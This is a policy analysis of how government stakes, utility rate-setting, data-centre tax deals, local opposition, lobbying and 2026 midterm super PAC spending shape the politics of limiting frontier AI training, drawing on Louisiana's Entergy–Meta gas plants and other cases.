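| Shareholder | The United States buys 9.9% of Intel, August 2025 | Part of the value of its shares |
| Lender or guarantor | The EU plans a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", February 2025 | Money only if a project fails |
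| Customer | The Pentagon signs contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, July 2025 | Slower improvement in the products it buys |
| Landlord | The US Department of Energy chooses four federal sites for data centres, July 2025 | Rent, if a site stays empty |
| Tax collector | Ten companies, many of them American, pay over half of Ireland's corporation tax, 2024 | Tax on lower profits |
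| Taker of a share of exports | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay the United States 15% of revenue from certain chip sales to China, August 2025 | Income from lost sales |

The US government's stake in Intel is by far the largest of 43 investments that the second Trump administration has announced (Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*). The government paid $8.9 billion for it, with $5.7 billion coming from unspent grants under the Chips Act, a 2022 law to support American chip making (The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026)). The stake's value rose to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion. That is under 1% of what the federal government spends in a year, so the money alone is unlikely to decide American policy on AI limits, though the political embarrassment of a large public loss could influence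 it more.

The export payments create a more direct conflict of interest. In December 2025, President Trump said the government would allow Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The government therefore earns money when its rival buys chips it could use to train frontier models, and would lose some of that income if both countries agreed to a cap.

The European Commission wants its gigafactories to train very large models, so a cap on training could undermine their main purpose. Japan's support is mostly further up the supply chain. Its 2025 budget set aside ¥100 billion to buy shares in Rapidus, a new chip maker. If training were capped, Rapidus could still sell chips for many other uses.

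Several governments own shares in AI developers through investors they control. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX is an investor in OpenAI (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, owns part of the French developer Mistral. In China, funds controlled by the city of Hangzhou invested in the developer Zhipu in March 2025.

The US government doesn't yet seem to own a share of any frontier developer. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it a 5% stake. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that this would raise questions about regulatory conflicts. When a later interviewer asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). As of July, Anthropic had reportedly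 not discussed the idea with his administration.

### Whether state ownership weakens regulation

Some governments have for decades owned tobacco companies that they also regulate. In China, the same officials run the state cigarette company and the agency that regulates it. China joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2005, but two decades later it still had no national law against smoking in indoor public places. Japanese law requires the government to own over a third of Japan Tobacco, and the finance ministry both holds the shares and oversees the industry.

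Thailand's government owns the country's main cigarette maker, yet in 2019 Thailand became the first country in Asia to require plain cigarette packaging. A surcharge on tobacco and alcohol also gives a public health agency its own income, and the agency argues for stricter rules. Control of tobacco policy may therefore matter as much as ownership of the company.

Private owners aren't necessarily easier to regulate. *Exploring the impact of foreign direct investment on tobacco consumption in the former Soviet Union* (Gilmore and McKee, 2005) found that smoking increased in countries where international tobacco companies invested heavily and hardly changed in the others. The two groups of countries also differed in other ways, so private investment may not explain the whole gap. Still, an inefficient state monopoly can do less harm than a private company that is good at selling cigarettes.

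Evidence from energy companies suggests that state owners can change direction more easily than private ones. Ontario's government owned all of the province's coal power plants, so it could order them to close without having to compensate private owners or fight them in court. The last plant stopped burning coal in 2014. Steffen, Karplus and Schmidt (2022) found in *State ownership and technology adoption* that state-owned utilities in the EU were more likely than private ones to invest in renewable energy, especially where climate policy was strong.

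A state may sell an asset rather than close it. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, sold its German lignite mines and power plants in 2016. The sale cut Vattenfall's own emissions, but the plants kept running under a new owner.

Governments may be willing to give up some of what they have invested in AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia has moved money from NEOM, a planned $500 billion megacity, to AI infrastructure, and it could presumably pull money out of data centres too (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, 2026). In late 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly told some state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips. This suggests Beijing will accept losses on equipment when it has a strong enough reason, although its reason in that case was to help Chinese chip makers.

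The amount of control that comes with the shares therefore matters. Ontario could order its coal plants to close because it owned them outright. The United States has no seat on Intel's board, and a 5% stake in OpenAI would give it little power over what the company trains. Small stakes like these give a government a reason to want high profits but little extra power to stop a dangerous project, so they could make regulation harder than full ownership or no ownership would.

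A government with a financial interest in the industry can still act against one of its companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the United States required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. By then, the government owned part of Intel and had arranged to take a share of some chip exports. But it owned no part of Anthropic, so the case doesn't show what it would have done as a shareholder.

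### National champions and stakes abroad

A national champion is a company that a government supports because it wants a strong domestic competitor in an important industry. Governments can start protecting a champion long before it has many assets to lose. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the EU's AI Act. France was promoting Mistral at the time, and Germany had hopes for its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Neither company owned data centres on today's scale, so hope for a future industry explains this opposition better than money already invested does. The act still passed with binding rules for those models.

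Cross-border investment can give two governments an interest in the same project. In May 2025, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Abu Dhabi's MGX, Mistral and Nvidia announced plans for a very large AI campus near Paris. If France later wanted to limit what the campus could train, it would have to consider its relations with Abu Dhabi as well as its own investment. The American chip maker GlobalFoundries also has two governments as investors. Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala owns about 73%, and The National reports that the United States added the company to its portfolio in July 2026.

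A company owned by a foreign government can obstruct regulation, as Vattenfall did in Germany. In 2009, it brought an international arbitration claim against Germany over environmental conditions on a coal plant in Hamburg, and the settlement loosened them. Vattenfall relied on a treaty that protects foreign energy investments, and an AI investor would need a similar treaty to do the same.

Dependence across borders can also make a limit easier to impose. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia created a state-owned AI company, Humain, which later agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI is developing a $30 billion campus in the United Arab Emirates. Both countries need American permission to import the best chips, so they would probably have to accept a limit that Washington insisted on. They would have much more reason to resist if the limit applied to their campuses but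 not to those in the United States.

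## Utilities, energy developers and host regions

Unlike a national government, a household in northern Louisiana often can't choose whether to put money into AI infrastructure. It buys electricity from the local monopoly, Entergy Louisiana, which plans to build ten gas plants for one customer, Meta. If a limit on frontier AI closed Meta's campus, the household might have to help pay for the plants. How much it would pay depends on how regulators set electricity prices and on contracts that are partly secret.

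### How a utility profits from building

In many American states, one company supplies all the electricity in an area and a public commission sets its prices. The commission lets the company collect enough revenue each year to cover:

operating costs + depreciation + tax + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is what the utility has invested in plants and lines, minus the depreciation customers have already paid. The allowed return covers interest for lenders and profit for shareholders.

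Suppose a utility builds a gas plant for $1 billion, half from shareholders and half from lenders. The commission allows shareholders a 10% annual return on their investment, so their profit in the first year is $50 million. The table is also based on a 5% interest rate on the debt, a 30-year plant life, operating costs of $20 million a year excluding fuel, and tax equal to a quarter of the profit.

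| What customers pay, in millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 20 | 20 |
| Depreciation | 33 | 33 |
| Interest | 25 | 13 |
| Shareholders' profit | 50 | 25 |
| Tax | 13 | 6 |
| Total | 141 | 97 |

Profit shrinks as the plant depreciates, so the utility has to keep building to maintain its profit. Saving customers money can also reduce that profit. Renting the same capacity from another company for $120 million would save customers $21 million in the first year, but the utility would normally pass on the rent at cost and earn nothing from it.

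In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that this kind of regulation leads companies to use too much capital. Their argument applies only when the allowed return is higher than investors would have accepted. If shareholders would have accepted 8%, the extra 2 percentage points are worth $10 million a year in this example, and a bigger plant would earn them more. Economists who have tested for this effect have had mixed results. Commissions can refuse to make customers pay for wasteful projects, but they are less likely to refuse when there is a huge new customer, because the utility can show that someone wants the power.

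T&D World reports that Entergy raised its four-year capital plan by $14 billion because of its deal with Meta, and that the plan doesn't yet include the renewable and nuclear projects Entergy has discussed. If Entergy's finances matched the example, the $14 billion would earn shareholders about $700 million a year once all of it was in the rate base. Energy Connects calls data centres a significant opportunity for utilities for this reason.

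But a cap on frontier training would mainly threaten plants the utility hasn't built yet, since its existing gas plants would stay in the rate base. In this respect a utility is more like Nvidia, which loses money when customers stop ordering, than like Meta, which loses when its equipment sits idle.

### Ten gas plants for one customer

In August 2025, the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved three gas plants totaling 2,262 megawatts for Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish. Environmental, consumer and industrial groups had objected, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). In March 2026, Entergy announced seven more plants. Together, the ten plants would total 7.5 gigawatts and increase the capacity of Louisiana's grid by more than 30% (Fortune, 2026).

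The contract for the first three plants lasts 15 years, roughly half the average life of a gas turbine, as News From The States points out. In the example above, customers would still owe half the plant's price when the contract ends, and would have to pay $97 million the following year.

Larry Hand, Entergy's vice-president for regulatory affairs, said that if Meta left after 15 years, the plants would be "a gift paid for by Meta" that could replace Entergy's ageing ones (BIZ Magazine). Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) gives this some support by listing four generators that the company expected to need between 2041 and 2044 anyway. But Hand assumes that Meta stays for the full term. His argument is also weaker for the seven later plants, since the first three would already meet much of that need.

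The settlement refers to minimum monthly charges, guarantees from the parent company, credit insurance and an early termination fee, which would help protect other customers if Meta left early. Meta also pays outright for some substations and power lines, so Entergy can't put their cost into the rate base.

Other customers would still bear some of the risk. The settlement treats the three plants as resources for all customers and entitles Entergy to a reasonable opportunity to recover what it prudently spends on them. Entergy will set aside some of Meta's payments to cover later costs. If that money runs out, Entergy can ask the commission to let it collect the shortfall, up to its allowed return. The commission also never approved the contract between Entergy and Meta. News From The States reports that Entergy claims it can change the contract without the commission's permission if it gives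 notice.

Before the commission voted, Entergy's lawyer conceded that there "may be a little bit of a gap" if costs overran and Meta left early (The Lens). At least one of the plants has since gone over its original budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven*). If Meta left five years into a plant's 30-year life, five-sixths of the plant's cost would still be unpaid. The public version of the settlement omits the size of the termination fee, so outsiders can't tell how much of the unpaid cost the fee would cover.

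Meta's four-year lease with Blue Owl adds to the uncertainty. Louisiana's Public Service Commission declined consumer groups' request to investigate whether the lease weakened customer protections (Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe Into*). The lease and the electricity contract are separate, so leaving the building shouldn't by itself end Meta's payments for power.

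The second agreement is safer for customers in one way, because a Meta subsidiary will cover all costs for 20 years instead of 15 (Straight Arrow News's *In race for AI data centers, regulators move to fast-track Louisiana gas*). But it is much larger. WWNO's *Advocates cite lack of transparency, rising costs as regulators fast-track second Meta* (2026) gives estimates of over $16 billion for the seven plants and over $21 billion in total, while S&P Global gives $12.9 billion for the plants. Entergy predicts the agreement will benefit other customers by $2.65 billion over two decades, but it didn't answer Straight Arrow News's questions about the savings.

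### How the regulator handled the second agreement

In April 2026, the commission voted 4–1 to let Entergy skip competitive bidding for the seven plants and to decide within eight months. It also waived the usual recommendation from an independent judge. WWNO links these changes to a governor's order meant to make Louisiana more attractive to large industrial investors. This looks like structural power, since the state changed its rules to attract investment.

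Entergy also influenced the commission directly. Hand wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions on two occasions, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Tracked changes*.

In July, a judge ordered Meta to hand over its evidence on jobs, investment and how much power the campus would need. Commissioners overruled her 3–1 in August (WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key* (2026)). At the meeting, Commissioner Davante Lewis accused his colleagues of finding exceptions to their rules whenever the exceptions favoured Entergy and Meta (transcript, Louisiana Public Service Commission (2026)). The commission's own staff, who are not elected, had also opposed the request before the judge ruled.

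Entergy won over some of its critics with concessions. The Sierra Club and a renewable-energy association signed the 2025 settlement, in which Entergy agreed to try to obtain 500 megawatts of solar power within six months.

All of this helped a data centre get electricity, which is much easier than defeating a limit on frontier AI. If a limit covered only training, Meta could use the campus for inference and keep paying its bills. A halt that also covered inference would put other customers at greater risk, because Meta might eventually end the contract. A commissioner who had opposed the gas plants could then have a good reason to oppose the halt too, to protect households from paying for the plants.

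### Making the data centre pay

Many utilities now have large-load tariffs, special terms for very large customers that can include long contracts, minimum bills, financial guarantees and exit fees. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, cites a count by the consultancy E3 of at least 38 such tariffs since 2018, including 30 in 2025 and 2026. One of them, from American Electric Power's Ohio utility, is meant to protect other customers from speculative projects and abandoned assets.

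Suppose a data centre reserves 500 megawatts, and the utility charges $100 million a year for the plants and lines needed to supply it. If the owner paid only for the power it used, closing the site would leave the utility to recover the $100 million from other customers, minus whatever it earned by selling the spare power. With a minimum bill of 80% of the annual charge, the owner would still owe $80 million a year until the contract ended, and other customers would have to cover at most $20 million a year.

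The tariff therefore moves most of the risk from households to the data centre's owner, which gives the owner more to lose from a limit that idles the site. Switching everything off would save the owner the $100 million without a minimum bill but only $20 million with one, so the minimum bill adds $80 million to the cost of each idle year. Because households bear less of the risk, regulators have less need to protect them from a limit.

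This could make limits either easier or harder to pass. A household with a few dollars at stake is unlikely to lobby, while a company that owes $80 million a year probably will. But the guarantees and exit fees discourage companies from reserving power they may never need, so utilities will probably build fewer plants that depend on AI demand.

### Energy companies without a guaranteed return

Only some power companies have their profits set by a commission. PJM, which runs the largest regional grid in the United States, holds auctions in which plant owners compete to be paid for promising that their plants will be available when demand peaks. The winners generally get the same price per megawatt, so a fairly small rise in demand can greatly increase the total cost.

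Suppose a region needs 100 gigawatts and the auction price is $50,000 per megawatt, so customers pay $5 billion. If new data centres raise demand by 5% and the price doubles, customers pay $10.5 billion. About $5 billion of the increase goes to plants that were already running.

Depp cites a report that a recent PJM auction added $6.3 billion in charges across 13 states and the District of Columbia. E3 estimated that growth in peak demand, mostly from data centres, caused about half of an earlier rise in the auction price from 2024–25 to 2025–26. It attributed the other half to plant closures, supply problems and flaws in the market's rules.

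The owners of these existing plants gain from the buildout without building anything for it. They could also lose quickly from a limit, because a drop in demand would lower the price at the next auction. A regulated utility, by contrast, would keep its return on plants it had already built.

Other energy companies have longer commitments. Microsoft's agreement to support the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island lasts 20 years. Entergy has signed a 20-year gas supply agreement for Meta's plants, S&P Global reports, and a pipeline company wants to build 13 miles of pipe to serve them.

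### What host regions gain

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centres. They provide close to half of its property-tax revenue, which has helped the county lower the tax rate on homes. Most of that revenue comes from taxing computer equipment rather than buildings, so it depends on companies continuing to replace their chips. In the earlier example of a company that stopped buying chips, the value on its books fell by a third in one year and by 60% in two. A county that taxed that value would lose revenue just as quickly.

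This dependence gives Loudoun a strong reason to oppose a limit that stopped companies buying new equipment. Even so, in 2025 the county's board ended developers' automatic right to build data centres on suitably zoned land and began reviewing each proposal.

Many places collect much less because they offer tax exemptions to attract data centres. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center information* says Meta's Louisiana campus is receiving $3.3 billion in tax breaks. The Lens reports that Meta has pledged 500 permanent jobs there. That works out at $6.6 million in tax breaks per job. That figure may fall if Meta adds jobs as the campus grows. However, opponents doubt that Meta will create even 500, and commissioners have allowed it to withhold the evidence that could settle the matter.

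Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical data centre needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 once it is running. Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, promotes Entergy's new gas plants as a source of thousands of construction and technology jobs. Construction workers and their employers need new projects, so a limit on new clusters would hurt them even if every existing data centre stayed open. Towns that depend on taxes from existing data centres would have more to lose from a limit that closed those centres than from one that only blocked new ones.

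### Opposition from neighbours and electricity customers

The buildout has also created opponents, who complain mainly about electricity bills and water. According to Heatmap, companies cancelled at least 25 data-centre projects in 2025, nearly 100 projects faced some opposition, and more than 60 local governments had restricted data centres by early 2026. By August, McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local governments with restrictions.

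Heatmap found that places with rising bills are more likely to restrict data centres. Aurora, Illinois, imposed a 180-day moratorium after many complaints from residents. It is in a county that already has over 1.5 gigawatts of data centres, and residential electricity rates there are at a three-year high. Johnson County, Iowa, imposed a one-year moratorium even though developers had shown almost no interest in building there, which suggests that opposition can spread faster than construction.

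Data centres don't always raise bills. Depp cites a Georgia plan that would cut a typical household's bill by about $50 a year, with much of the saving coming from large new customers. He also cites an industry-funded report by E3, which found no quantitative evidence that other customers have systematically subsidised data centres in the past. Whether bills rise probably depends on local power supply and on how regulators divide the costs. But people can blame data centres for higher bills even when the main cause is something else.

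In Louisiana, some opponents would ordinarily have little to do with AI policy. Dustin McAnn, a cattle farmer, found a survey stake in front of his barn and learned from neighbours that Entergy wanted to run a power line for Meta across his pasture. He founded a landowners' coalition, which sued the commission in November (WWNO's *Entergy wants their land for Meta’s power lines. They’re suing the regulators* (2026)). Entergy has gone to court to obtain rights over 14 other tracts (WWNO's *Entergy says Meta power lines serve ‘public purpose’ in Lincoln Parish land* (2026)). In early December, groups asked a judge to stop the commission's 16 December vote on the seven plants (Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas*).

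Entergy wanted to buy a large gas plant in Texas, but the purchase fell through because of the cost to customers, according to Straight Arrow News' *Louisiana utility’s plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost*. A consultant had estimated that the purchase could add $8 or more to an average customer's bill (Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026)).

### The Texas freeze

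In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until the state had finished an audit. Companies had asked to connect about 1,800 projects with a combined demand of 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak. Data centres accounted for about 90% of that demand. When the state asked 377 companies for details of their plans, only 28 replied.

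The freeze matters more than a county moratorium because Texas has so much land and power. It also shows that a Republican governor in a business-friendly state will interrupt construction when it threatens the grid. But many of the applications were probably speculative, and removing them would help companies that intend to build, so the freeze could speed up some projects after delaying them.

Depp opposes moratoria because he thinks demand for data centres moves elsewhere. He's probably right about a ban in a single county. Relocating is harder when several large states restrict construction at once, and waiting for a grid connection is expensive. Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power, though this can cost more. Local opposition can therefore raise the cost of the buildout without stopping it.

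This fits the idea of feedback that undermines an investment, because construction helps produce the opposition. So far the effect on total spending seems small. Between January and October, the four largest builders all raised their spending plans for 2026, while the number of local restrictions was growing.

### Whether these opponents would support limits on AI

People can oppose a nearby data centre without objecting to AI. In a July 2026 poll cited by Depp, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community, but this is weak evidence of what they think about frontier training. Caleb Max, who runs an AI trade group, told Heatmap that polls show that data centres are less popular than the use of AI. The lawyer for the Louisiana landowners says their case is about how the commission adopted its fast-track rule, not whether the rule is good.

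Many of these objections also have local remedies. A large-load tariff can address the fear of higher bills, and a developer can move a power line or use a different cooling system. A cap on frontier training would do little for the neighbours of an existing campus, since running current models also needs power and water. A halt to building new clusters would help them more, and could bring together people worried about their land and people worried about dangerous AI. The two groups might disagree again if companies offered to build in another state.

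People's interests can also change after a data centre opens. Before construction, a household can avoid the risk of paying for new power plants by helping to stop the project. Once the plants are in the rate base, the household benefits if Meta stays and pays for them. A household that opposed a campus in 2026 could therefore, in 2031, oppose a limit that would close it.

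## Lobbying and election spending compared with oil, finance and defence

Households and local officials mostly deal with data centres through state commissions and town councils, but the companies that own or rent data centres can also hire lobbyists in Washington and pay for election advertisements. Their political spending has grown quickly. In the 2026 midterm elections, two AI-funded networks together spent at least $117 million. But the networks disagreed about regulation, and some older industries still spend far more on lobbying.

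### How much each industry spends

American law requires organisations to disclose what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. Under separate rules for election money, companies can't give directly to federal candidates, but they can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that buy advertisements for or against candidates without coordinating with them.

| | Federal lobbying in 2025, in millions of dollars | Examples of 2026 election money, in millions of dollars | People employed |
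|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 6 | 117 from two networks that their executives help to fund | Thousands |
| Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia | 72 | 65 that Meta set aside for state races | About 2 million worldwide, mostly at Amazon |
| Oil and gas | About 150 | 20 from Koch Inc. to one committee | Under half a million in extraction and drilling |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 711 | 166 from the cryptocurrency committee Fairshake | About 9 million |
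| Defence | 50 for Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and RTX | 8 in contributions to campaigns | About 2 million, including civil aerospace |

The rows come from different counts, so only the large gaps between them are meaningful. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* gives the lobbying totals for OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives those for the five larger companies. The finance total is from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, in a newsletter that Political Emails (2026) archived.

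Inside Climate News reports that the oil and gas industry spent about $71 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025. An OpenSecrets researcher told Bloomberg that the industry was spending roughly as much as electric utilities, which were heading for $150 million (Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025)). The lobbying database Legis1 covers the three defence contractors, and PaidForPolitics' *Who spends election money on defense spending and war policy?* (2026) covers the defence industry's campaign contributions. The job numbers are rough and come from government statistics, company reports and trade associations.

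Even totals for a single company vary. Legis1 puts Lockheed Martin's at $17.5 million, while Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, a republished OpenSecrets article, gives $15.7 million. Legis1 says such gaps usually come from applying different rules to the same filings.

Technology companies spend little on lobbying relative to their revenue. Lockheed Martin's revenue is about $75 billion a year, so on OpenSecrets' figure it spent about $210 on lobbying per $1 million of revenue. Meta, with revenue of about $200 billion, spent about $130 per $1 million, and Alphabet, with about $400 billion, spent $33 per $1 million.

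The frontier developers are catching up in lobbying spending. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports third-quarter spending of $1.53 million for OpenAI and $2.11 million for Anthropic. Together, the two companies spent $9.4 million in nine months, already about 50% more than in all of 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

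Older lobbies also employ many people with government experience. According to *Energy Sector Has Spent Hundreds of Millions of Dollars on Lobbying* (Hughes, 2025), the whole American energy sector had about 2,200 lobbyists in the first half of 2025, nearly half of them former government employees.

### Who counts as the AI industry

AI is a minor lobby under the narrowest definition, which covers only companies whose main business is developing frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent less than half as much on lobbying in 2025 as Lockheed Martin did.

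Adding the four largest builders of data centres and Nvidia brings the total to about $78 million. That is more than the three defence contractors spent, about half of what oil and gas spent, and about a ninth of what finance spent. The $78 million includes lobbying unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's on deliveries and Meta's on children's use of social media.

OpenSecrets' electronics category is broader still. The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space* reports that only the pharmaceutical industry spent more on lobbying than electronics in the second quarter of 2025. Pharmaceutical companies spent $105.4 million, 38% more than electronics. Electronics therefore spent about $76 million in three months, more than oil and gas spent in six.

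Lobbying spending can also be counted by subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The figure includes all the income from any report that mentions AI, which overstates AI lobbying when the client also lobbied on tax or trade. The search terms included smart glasses and self-driving cars. The figure also leaves out companies' own lobbyists, which understates the total.

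Some of these clients want to restrict AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists over $1 million to defend copyright, about as much as Nvidia paid outside firms. Truthout counted 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025, including hospitals that want to buy the technology and civil rights groups worried about surveillance. Few of these organisations own assets that would sit unused if frontier training were capped.

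AI therefore ranks anywhere from far below the older lobbies to above oil and defence, depending on how the industry is defined. Only finance ranks above it on all these measures. For limits on frontier AI, the most useful definition probably includes the developers, the data centre owners and Nvidia, because they would lose the most from such limits.

### Lobbying and the size of the buildout

The largest owners of AI infrastructure mostly haven't increased their lobbying as they've built more, which is what we'd expect them to do if they lobby to protect what they've built. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2024, while their data centres multiplied. Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $1 on lobbying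 in 2025 for every $6,200 of capital expenditure.

Most of the rapid growth in lobbying spending has come from companies that own fewer data centres. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 61% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz more than tripled its payments to outside lobbyists in 2025. These companies have a lot of future profit to defend, but other companies own much of the equipment that would sit idle under a limit on frontier AI.

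This is fairly weak evidence against a simple version of the lock-in claim. Amazon and Microsoft already had large lobbying operations, which can take on a new subject without a larger budget. They may also rely on trade associations, or on governments' fear of losing their investment. Meta fits the claim better, since it raised its lobbying spending to $26.3 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. But Meta was also lobbying on children's safety, so AI may not explain all of the increase.

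The companies' lobbying filings cover a wide range of subjects. Infobae reports that Anthropic lobbied on chip export controls, children's online safety and a bill to make data centres pay more of their electricity costs. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for frontier models and legal protection for competitors that share safety information. So not all of the money these companies spend on AI lobbying is available to oppose limits, and some of it may support rules they favour.

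### Lobbying in Brussels

Technology ranks higher in the European Union. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the EU's transparency register to estimate that digital companies and their associations spent €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta alone reported €10 million. The groups counted the equivalent of 890 full-time digital lobbyists, more than the European Parliament's 720 members.

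In 2014, Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that the financial industry spent about €120 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. It and other campaign groups later found that five large oil companies and their lobby groups spent €251 million between 2010 and 2018, or about €28 million a year. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and kinds of organisation, and companies report their own spending, often within wide ranges. It still suggests that the technology industry spends at least as much as finance in Brussels, but far less in Washington.

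One likely reason is that the EU has passed binding laws on digital markets, online content and AI, so the companies have more rules there to oppose or shape. If that's right, lobbying in Washington would rise sharply once Congress seriously considered a limit on frontier AI.

### The two AI networks in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single set of federal AI rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife are also among its main donors. OpenAI says that no outside political group speaks for it.

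Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and support stricter rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related nonprofit, according to 444's *Már most 40 százalékkal többet adakoztak nagyvállalatok az amerikai félidős választásokra* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections. Such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigning.

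Both networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large sum, punished a few candidates who opposed the industry and supported friendly candidates in both parties.

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

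Leading the Future kept Bores, a prominent opponent, out of Congress despite being outspent almost two to one, but the new member isn't obviously friendlier to the industry. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." The spending also angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit republished. Another donor, Ron Conway, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

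In the general election for South Carolina's Senate seat, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. However, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a Democratic wave that also swept Texas, so Graham might have lost even without the dispute over data centres.

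Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won, including Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had designed two of the most extensive state AI laws.

Some of the winning candidates that Leading the Future backed may not support its programme. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it helped most, called for federal guardrails. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

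### What voters said about AI

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. Exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* found that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Stan reports that voters in the same election rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The 56% figure probably exaggerates how many votes AI changed. People can call several issues a major factor, and a Democrat who worries about data centres might have voted Democratic anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted before the election that polls didn't yet show AI ranking high among the issues that decided votes.

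Voters may also dislike the money. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, surveyed over 3,000 likely voters, and about three-quarters said AI-linked support would make them less likely to back a candidate, according to the news site Arab48. People often say this about unpopular donors and then vote for their usual party. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

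### Why the election totals differ

News organisations published very different totals, largely because they counted different things.

| Count | What it covers | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Leading the Future, at least | 54 |
| Bloomberg | Public First, by its own figures | 63 |
| Tech Influence Watch, cited by Stan | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | 79 |
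| The Intercept | Both networks, primaries only | 50.7 |
| TechCrunch | Leading the Future, primaries only | 27.4 |

The last figure comes from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's article. Subtracting it from The Intercept's total would leave about $23 million for Public First's primaries. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, bringing its total spending on candidates to about $37 million. Bloomberg's higher figure probably includes state races, such as Donalds's, and other costs that the two narrower counts leave out.

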